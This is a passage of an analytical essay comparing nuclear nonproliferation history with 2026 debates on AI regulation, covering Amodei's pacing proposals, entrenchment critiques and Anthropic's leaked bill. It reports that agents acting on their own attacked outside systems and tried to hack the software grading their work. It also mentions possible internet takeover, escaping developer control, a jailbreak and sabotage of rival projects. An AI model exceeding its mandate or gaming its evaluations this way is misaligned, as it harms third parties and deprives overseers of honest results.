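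Verdier argues that the superpowers did best to set modest terms for everyone and make private deals with the countries these did not persuade, because a reward large enough for the most reluctant country would be wasted on most of the others. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little use for a bomb and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that its decision would depend on whether West Germany built one.

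South Korea needed more pressure. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. It gave up the plant after the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building, and promised to keep American troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew.

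Until 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union also had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, which other countries needed. The treaty let countries that hadn't signed it buy fuel under looser inspections than its members accepted. The two suppliers closed this loophole by demanding the same inspections from everyone, so a country gained little by refusing to sign.

### Why the superpowers enforced it together

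Scholars used to disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a grand bargain that most countries wanted or a cartel that the superpowers imposed on them. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most countries prefer a world with few nuclear states, even if they have to give up the bomb themselves, but they will comply only if they expect their rivals to do without it too. A few governments want the bomb whatever anyone else does, and somebody has to stop them because their neighbours may abandon the treaty if they get it.

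*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of scholars' reviews, gives two reasons why the superpowers had to act together: to share the burden and to avoid exploitation. If Washington threatened a country and Moscow then offered it protection, the country would become Washington's enemy and Moscow's friend. Each superpower could be strict with its own allies only if it expected the other not to take advantage.

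Coercion is worthwhile only if most countries comply willingly. The cost of 30 in the earlier example might cover threats and inducements for three governments determined to resist. If thirty governments resisted, the cost would be 300, three times what the ban is worth to the whole world, and no sharing arrangement between two powers could justify that. But persuasion alone would not be enough either, because willing countries would have no assurance that the unwilling ones would comply.

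Coe and Vaynman call this superpower collusion, in which rival great powers act together to keep a capability from everyone else. They prefer "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. Well into the 1960s, each superpower still saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think trouble with newly nuclear allies changed the superpowers' minds, since France was defying the United States within NATO and China had quarrelled with the Soviet Union.

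To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it, and the results support their predictions. Coe and Vaynman also document cases in which both superpowers pressed reluctant countries to join, responded to suspicious activity, and withheld help from governments that wanted the bomb.

They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. This is harder to establish than the collusion itself, because records of threats and sanctions can show that the superpowers enforced the rules, but nobody can observe how many countries would have built bombs without them. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks recent research on how far Washington went to prevent proliferation has done much to undermine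 the idea of a grand bargain. If he is right, fewer countries were willing to forgo the bomb than the model suggests, and enforcement took more effort.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts this account of why they began. He thinks they did so mainly because the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States. Once both countries were vulnerable, sharing nuclear weapons with allies looked much more dangerous, and each wanted a settlement in Europe. Moscow worried most about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it.

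### Other countries' safety as a by-product

The United States had self-interested reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that this was a separate aim of American policy, alongside containing communism and opening up world trade. Presidents pursued it through treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats of force, applied to friends as well as enemies. The United States threatened to isolate West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan if they built bombs, and promised to protect them if they did not. It even encouraged Britain, its closest ally, to give up its nuclear weapons or put them under American control.

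Gavin explains in *To Stem the Tide* (2015) that the main motive was to preserve the United States' freedom to act as it pleased around the world. It had the strongest conventional forces and the largest economy, but a much weaker state could cancel much of that advantage with a nuclear weapon. He calls the bomb "the great equalizer", which is close to what Meselson had said about anthrax. An official in George W. Bush's administration said, "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

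American Affairs quotes a 1992 American planning document that shows the same motive after the Cold War. The document warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt "Germany, Japan, and other industrial powers" to acquire nuclear weapons, which might be a first step toward global competition with the United States.

Gavin does not think Washington was trying to provide global security as a public good, though he allows that this and other public goods "may be welcome by-products". The benefit to global security may have been large. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2015, and nobody had used one in war since 1945. Most analysts in 1965 would have been delighted by such a forecast but would not have believed it. Gavin gives American policy a key part of the credit, while acknowledging that it was expensive and sometimes led to war.

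A selfish motive for restricting AI can usefully outlast a change of president, but it gives way when the leading power cares more about something else. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, explained that although Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

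The historian Hal Brands cites Brown's remark in the Maddux and Macdonald forum. He finds the new research largely persuasive and thinks American efforts were fairly successful, but he suspects that some scholars have overstated how consistently Washington opposed the Pakistani programme. Nuti goes further, arguing that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake, and he wants historians to spend more time on the exceptions.

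After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, the United States still pressed all three to keep them hidden and not to test them. Open tests might have pushed neighbouring countries to build their own. This restriction was much weaker than what Washington had wanted, but South Africa, for one, kept its weapons secret until it decided to dismantle them.

The Pakistani case resembles Eichengreen's story about exchange rates, in which a large country lets a small one break the rules because punishing it would be too burdensome. It also suggests that a leader's willingness to enforce rules depends on the burden of enforcement as well as the gain. The United States would probably still have preferred a Pakistan without the bomb in 1980, but pressing for that had become more burdensome.

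### What happens when the superpowers stop cooperating

American influence over other countries' nuclear programmes has since weakened because buyers can turn to other suppliers. Anderson and colleagues report that American companies supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Chinese and Russian companies supplied nineteen. When Vietnam negotiated a nuclear agreement with the United States in 2014, it would make only a non-binding statement that it did not intend to enrich uranium. The United States had to accept this because Japan and Russia were both willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

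Relations between the great powers have worsened too. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes how Russia once helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme and apply United Nations sanctions to North Korea. Russia has since come to rely on both countries for arms in its war against Ukraine and now resists pressure on them. China has called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea. The United States contributed to the breakdown by abandoning the Iran agreement in 2018.

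The brief argues that all three powers would still benefit from working together, since the old system protected their dominance and kept their neighbours from arming. That is plausible, but their common interest in the system has not stopped them from undermining it. As with Pakistan in 1979, a war made keeping a useful supplier more important than upholding a nonproliferation rule.

### The same argument about AI

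Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the United States and China can repeat the superpowers' success, this time with AI. They expect the two countries to go on competing for military and economic strength, but think both have reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

One of their examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI system that could guide a similar group through making and spreading a pathogen might help it kill far more people. An engineered epidemic that began in one of the two countries could easily reach the other.

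This argument for restriction applies only to capabilities that help attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technology spread widely when it mainly helps defence. They think biology favours attackers because a virus can spread much faster than scientists can develop a cure. They think attackers also have the advantage against power stations and water systems, whose operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot shut the equipment down. A web browser is easier to defend because it can be updated often. By their reasoning, then, a leader's interest in safety would sometimes be a reason to share AI.

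They propose three kinds of protection:

- Chip security would require sellers of advanced chips to obtain a licence that names the buyer, and owners to report any resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them. A chip could also estimate its own location from the time that signals take to reach it, and stop working if it crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its authorisation.
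- Information security would cover sensitive research as well as model weights, and guard against dishonest employees as well as hackers.
- Model security would train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests and have companies check who their customers are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for known pathogens.

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is in some ways easier than nuclear nonproliferation. The 1968 treaty asked governments to give up a weapon that many of them might have wanted. Few governments want terrorists to have AI that can design a virus, so most should be willing to help, and Coe and Vaynman thought such willingness made enforcement practical. Advanced chips also come from a few manufacturers, much as nuclear fuel once came mostly from two countries.

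Pariah states are a harder case than terrorists because a state that the United States treats as a pariah may be a partner of China. China has already protected North Korea from some sanctions over its nuclear weapons, and it might not agree to deny North Korea chips or models. An agreement that covers only terrorist groups therefore looks more realistic than one that also covers pariah states.

Even the narrow agreement would require sacrifices from both powers. China would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, although open weights have brought those companies users around the world. The United States would have to impose similar limits on its developers. Companies cannot replace governments here, because a company receives only a small part of the benefit of preventing an epidemic. It may still pay for safeguards to avoid lawsuits or keep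 its customers, but these reasons could justify less protection than a country would want.

Neither government is likely to cooperate if it thinks the other is about to use AI to dominate it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair their plan with a threat to sabotage any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals might begin by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If the threat worked, each power could help keep AI from terrorists with less fear that the other would pull far ahead. Nuti's account of the 1960s gives the idea some support, since he thinks the superpowers began to cooperate seriously once each was vulnerable to the other.

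But sabotage could start a war between two nuclear powers. A government that discovered an attack on its data centres might not know whether its rival wanted to stop a single project or was preparing for something larger. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and should develop cyberattacks so they do not have to use missiles. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer service.

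These precautions would make a misunderstanding less likely and less deadly. But the two governments would have to agree on which projects were too dangerous to allow, and a developer can train commercial and military models on the same chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a project without revealing its secrets, though they admit this is speculative.

Fear of war might also stop a government from carrying out its threat. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and Gavin writes that it even asked the Soviet Union to join, but it never attacked. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

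## The view that restriction mainly entrenches the leader

Critics argue that AI restrictions mainly entrench the leader, making its position harder to challenge. They suspect today's leading companies and governments of making a request similar to one the superpowers made about nuclear weapons. The Chinese government said it had built its bomb to break the great powers' nuclear monopoly. Within a few years, the superpowers were asking other countries to accept that monopoly for the sake of world peace.

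### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

The economic version of this argument goes back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules work mainly to its benefit, whereas most people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A few large firms gain enough from a favourable rule to pay for lobbyists, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to notice. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

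Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. In a price war, a firm loses money now and hopes to earn it back once its competitors are bankrupt. Higher costs, by contrast, hurt competitors immediately, and the firm can profit while they are still in business.

Suppose an established AI company spends $10 to serve each customer, a smaller rival spends $12, and both charge $20. A new testing rule adds $1 to the established company's cost, because it already runs most of the tests, and $5 to the rival's, because it has to hire a testing team. If the market price then rises to $23, the established company's margin grows from $10 to $12, while its rival's falls from $8 to $6. Some customers will stop buying at the higher price, but the established company still makes more profit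 than before if it keeps more than five-sixths of its sales.

The result depends on the price going up. If customers could switch to a free model that the rule did not cover, the price might rise by only half a unit, and the established company's margin would shrink. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore has less to gain from a testing rule that does not cover open-weight models.

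Some compliance costs are fixed, so they don't depend on how many customers a company has. A $10 million annual audit would take a fifth of a company's revenue if it earns $50 million, but only a thousandth if it earns $10 billion. Sacks had this problem in mind when he said big laboratories could absorb the costs of Amodei's plan.

Rules like these often have sincere supporters as well. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of American laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. A politician could please both groups while talking only about morality. Amodei is unusual because his critics describe him as both a moral believer in restriction and someone who stands to gain from it.

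### The disarmament promise

Governments can also use rules to hold back their competitors. Craig and Ruzicka (2013) make this charge against the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *The Nonproliferation Complex*. Under Article VI, the nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. At the time, many people thought other countries would not go without the bomb forever if the major powers kept theirs. But the article set no deadline for disarmament, and the treaty had no penalty for ignoring the promise. Countries without nuclear weapons, meanwhile, had to accept inspections straight away.

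Those countries had a chance to demand more in 1995, when the treaty came up for renewal. They could have extended it for a limited time, or threatened to abandon it unless the nuclear powers began to disarm. Instead, the conference extended it permanently without a vote. Canada led the public campaign for permanent extension while the great powers were "twisting arms behind the scenes", according to Craig and Ruzicka. They quote the political scientist Richard Betts, who concluded that the treaty had become a simple demand that countries without nuclear weapons stay that way.

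Craig and Ruzicka also blame the think tanks and university institutes that work on nonproliferation. Western governments and foundations paid for much of this work, and an institute that insisted on disarmament by its own funders risked losing its funding. Most chose to focus on smaller countries that might want the bomb. Craig and Ruzicka think this helped make war easier to justify, since American and British leaders could present the 2003 invasion of Iraq as nonproliferation.

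Craig and Ruzicka expect the treaty's unequal treatment of countries to weaken it eventually. Soon after Barack Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, he agreed to an $85 billion modernisation of the American arsenal. Countries that feel safe may put up with unequal treatment, but Craig and Ruzicka doubt that a frightened government would listen to moral appeals from Washington.

Their case has some weaknesses. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, although they kept enough to destroy any country. Craig and Ruzicka also argue that complete disarmament is impossible while states remain independent, because the last one to disarm could cheat and then threaten everyone else. If they are right, the failure to disarm is weak evidence of bad faith. They propose a world government that would control all nuclear technology, which seems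 even less likely than disarmament. They do not deny that the existing system helped persuade some countries to go without nuclear weapons.

Joseph Nye, who had worked on nonproliferation in Jimmy Carter's administration, defended the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states in 1986. He thought it could be morally acceptable if the nuclear states kept their weapons only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, tried to rely on them less and respected other countries' independence. These conditions all apply to the leading states, and the treaty gave other countries no way to enforce them.

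Amodei's plan for democracies to share chips only with one another is open to a similar objection. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually want to join the coalition. Members would have to accept some limits, such as safety tests for their own developers and a ban on using AI for repression. These limits go further than those the nuclear states accepted in 1968, but members would keep their strongest models. In November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek safety cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials could reasonably worry that slowing down while still short of chips would make their disadvantage permanent.

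### Amodei's June and September proposals

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory tests and a power to block models. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because, he said, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and he feared that an early law would make companies put most of their effort into the wrong tests. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

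He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed how good AI had become at finding security flaws. He now wanted models checked like aircraft, and thought the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage, publish a risk report at least twice a year, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, so the largest companies would pay the most.

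Amodei (2026) went further in the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he worried that it could soon advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including Hugging Face's, and had tried to hack the software that graded their work. He thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

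His plan has three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its promises and would examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Leading companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need the government's help because competition law restricts such agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".
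- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it.

Companies could continue to train models under this plan. Amodei wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have wanted to reassure investors and officials, but critics of entrenchment would also expect a leader to propose a slowdown that keeps every leader in place.

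Before Amodei proposed slowing down, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Sam Altman, also of OpenAI, backed Amodei's proposal within hours. Their support makes it less likely that the plan was simply a trick to help Anthropic beat OpenAI, though both companies might benefit if the firms behind them found it harder to catch up.

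### Sincere and still good for business

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, describes Amodei's plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The government would make every company adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which is how the established company in the earlier example kept its extra cost down to 1. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He still believes Amodei is sincere, and the most prominent critics did not accuse Amodei of lying.

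Karpf's main objection is that an industry cannot police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose enormous fines. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic would work beside people who earn several times as much, and might well apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also doubts the independence of METR, the testing organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, and quotes another writer's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

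This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but less convincing against Amodei's plan as a whole. Amodei wanted governments to make the evaluators compulsory, and in June he had asked for government to have the power to block models. To address some of the problems with evaluators, the June framework also suggested paying them from a common fund, making them wait before taking jobs with developers, and assigning the best ones to companies at random. However, Karpf's fears about self-regulation have some basis in Washington. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a model based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

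Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies' strategies, also thinks the concern about safety is real. But in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argues that slowing down would solve several business problems for the leading developers, because their models have improved so fast. He had previously argued that profits would go to companies that combine a model with the software that lets it carry out tasks. He is now less sure, partly because Microsoft now runs its own software with models from several developers and can replace one with another. A developer whose model is that easy to replace might welcome extra time to build products that are harder for customers to leave.

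Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be an attractive pitch. An agreement to slow down could make the spending easier to control, because a developer can save money without falling behind if its competitors slow down too.

In July, Amodei published an open letter calling for tighter chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation. *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a column in the state-run China Daily, accused him of using national security to protect a "closed-source monopoly business model" from cheaper open models. According to the column, Chinese models accounted for more than half of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models.

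The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese companies, but the commercial threat it describes is real. Anthropic would find it easier to charge high prices if customers could not download a similar model for free. The column is less persuasive when it treats the danger as a pretext. It describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, then praises the Chinese open model that helped investigators understand it. The incident may be a good argument for open models, but it also shows that advanced AI can do things its developers never intended. Amodei says he has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

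### Which developers the rules would cover

If Congress adopted the June framework, most small developers would be exempt. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with revenue of $50 million and a modest research budget would not have to pay for the $10 million audit. A company that had just passed $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on the audit, which would be a nuisance but would be unlikely to ruin the company.

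In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill in the House of Representatives with a similar threshold. Its binding requirements applied to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Sacks's argument about makers of small custom models therefore applies poorly to either proposal.

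The rules might still burden serious challengers, because a new company can cross the $1 billion spending line before it has sold anything. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED disagreed, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars and a handful of start-ups could qualify. Newcomers that spend this much are the most likely to threaten Anthropic's position, but they are also the most likely to build a dangerous model, so exempting them would weaken the law where it is most needed.

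The exemption for smaller companies might also shrink over time. Anthropic expects that training dangerous models will take less computing power in future, and suggests that lawmakers may want a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would make sense for safety, but it would also cover smaller developers, who would find the fixed costs harder to bear.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

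In October, Anthropic faced the opposite accusation, that the rules it wanted were too weak. Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

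The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

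Hashim found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim thought the draft was better, however, on companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

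The June framework had proposed several protections that were missing from the October draft. In June, Anthropic suggested licensing evaluators, rating them publicly and finding ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. It also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft would have overridden the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported. The draft did include one of the framework's options for preventing the government from abusing its power, which was going through the courts.

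This kind of self-interest differs from raising rivals' costs, because a weak rule costs competitors very little but can protect a leader from a stricter one. Stigler's argument covers both, since an industry that controls its own regulation can make it as strict or as weak as it prefers.

Anthropic may also have been afraid of the government. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against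 everyone. A company can have good reason to fear arbitrary treatment, but a law that protects it from hostile officials may also make it harder for competent ones to regulate it.

Anthropic defended the bill's main provisions. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said they would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. But after several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

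By the end of November, Amodei's public position was closer to his critics'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also said that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits if it had failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

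### When AI companies oppose regulation

Leading companies often oppose strict regulation, which they would usually ask for if it reliably helped them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, although it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Amodei writes that he had mixed feelings about the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation.

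In July 2026, more than two dozen American companies urged policymakers to support open-weight models and resist "premature" regulation, according to China Daily. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, which are much larger than the start-ups that such regulation is said to hurt. A company that leads one part of the industry can lose from a rule that helps the leader in another. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run open models as well as to those that run closed ones.

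Companies also bargain over regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June described the override of state laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and evaluators that would make a federal system work. If Congress enacted the override first, state laws could disappear before anything effective replaced them.

These cases weaken the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, because leading companies evidently expect many binding rules to hurt them more than help them. But the cases also support a more careful version, in which a company that likes regulation in general can still oppose each strict bill and then offer to write a milder one.

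### A rule can help the leader and still be worth having

In the earlier example, the testing rule raised the price by 3 and the established company's margin by 2. If the tests prevent harm worth 4 to each customer, customers are better off by 1 after paying the higher price, but if the tests prevent harm worth only 2, customers are worse off by 1. The company gains 2 per customer in both cases, so its profit doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. That depends on what the tests detect and what would happen without them.

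The government can sometimes keep a rule's safety benefit while removing the advantage it gives the leader. If the government paid 4 of the rival's 5 in testing costs, the rule would add 1 to each company's cost. The price would probably rise by about 1, and neither company's margin would change much. Taxpayers would cover the other 4, but they would also benefit if the tests prevented a disaster. Anthropic's framework already suggests public money for evaluators, and Congress could extend this to the companies that need evaluating.

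A rule that hurts the leader can also be unsafe. In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), a software engineer who believes Amodei is sincere, challenged him to accept a law that would cost Anthropic much more. It would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, so Anthropic would have to release Fable's weights on the day it began selling access. The law would probably slow development, as Gold intends, because companies would earn less from expensive new models. But anyone could then download the strongest commercial models and remove their safeguards, which might make the world more dangerous even if Amodei proved his sincerity by agreeing to the law.

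Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so on some occasions but not others. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model and wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost the company much, although newly listed shares can jump for many reasons.

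The independent supporters of regulation are better evidence that the safety case is more than a cover for Anthropic's interests. Calvin and Hashim want stricter rules than the company drafted. Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals even though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects to its part in the race. Yandle's bootleggers could quietly rely on the Baptists because both wanted the same law. But in October, the people who cared most about safety attacked Anthropic's bill, which they had seen only because somebody leaked the draft, and the company agreed to change part of it.

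## The view that leaders gain more by spreading the technology

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and also chose 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad with the government's help. A leader that only wanted to keep AI scarce would not support these sales. We should expect such support on the third view of leading powers, which holds that a leader usually has more to gain from customers than from secrecy.

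### What a leader gains from sharing

The simplest gain is money. Training a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so foreign sales help pay for the next model.

Sales also make customers dependent on the supplier. A ministry that has trained its staff and organised its records around one supplier's models will find it slow and expensive to switch. The supplier's government can threaten to cut off access, or may simply get a more sympathetic hearing. Krasner made a similar point about small countries that trade with a large one. And if enough customers use the same chips and software, other companies design their products to fit, and latecomers have to follow the leader's standards.

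The leader may also fear that a rival will supply whatever it withholds, so that the customer gets the technology anyway and the leader loses the money and the influence. This argument deserves some suspicion because it serves sellers' interests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, discussed a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. Companies often say that China will sell the chips in such a deal if America does not, but Toner agreed with her interviewer that China could not make them.

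### How the superpowers came to share nuclear technology

After 1945 the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted collaboration even with wartime partners Britain and Canada. But in December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered countries nuclear assistance if they gave up nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon started a similar one.

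Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, attribute this reversal to competition for followers. Each superpower led a group of weaker states and wanted to keep them loyal. Soviet criticism, which Colgan and Miller call "competitive shaming", made the United States look bad to its followers, and Washington responded with Atoms for Peace. Moscow then tried to make a better offer.

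Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) puts more weight on other sellers. By the early 1950s, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors and had few reservations about selling them. In her account, the superpowers entered the market to influence what buyers received and on what terms. Both explanations fit the American approach to India. The United States feared losing India to the Soviet Union, and it also thought that supplying a larger share of India's imports would help it prevent an Indian bomb.

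Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, took advantage of the rivalry between suppliers. After France agreed in 1951 to work with India on a reactor, the Indians told other Western suppliers just enough about the talks to worry them. A British official feared that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor, which was better than the French design and gave India more control. That July, while the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later volunteered details of what the Soviets might provide.

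Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could set four against each other in 210 combinations. In any of them, a supplier that insisted on strict inspections might lose to one that did not. India refused international inspections of the facilities it imported and made looser arrangements with each seller. It produced its first plutonium in 1964 with the help of American reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. India used that technology and a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its nuclear test in May 1974.

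### What closed the market

The superpowers had tried to limit this trade. In 1957 they helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that countries used nuclear imports peacefully. Colgan and Miller think they did so because sharing had begun to threaten their dominance over weaker states. But the superpowers still competed inside the agency. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), Moscow did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy, and it supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards.

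Relations between the superpowers had improved by the time of India's test. In 1975 they created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of exporting countries. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material, to countries that lacked them. Any exception would come with intrusive inspections. Members could still sell reactors, which cannot be used to make a bomb without one of those plants. France and West Germany joined only after the United States and the Soviet Union pressured them.

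South Korea's failure to buy a French reprocessing plant shows why the sellers mattered. The United States first suggested a multinational reprocessing centre as an alternative, and South Korea hoped to use this offer to bargain with France. The United States then concentrated on the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal.

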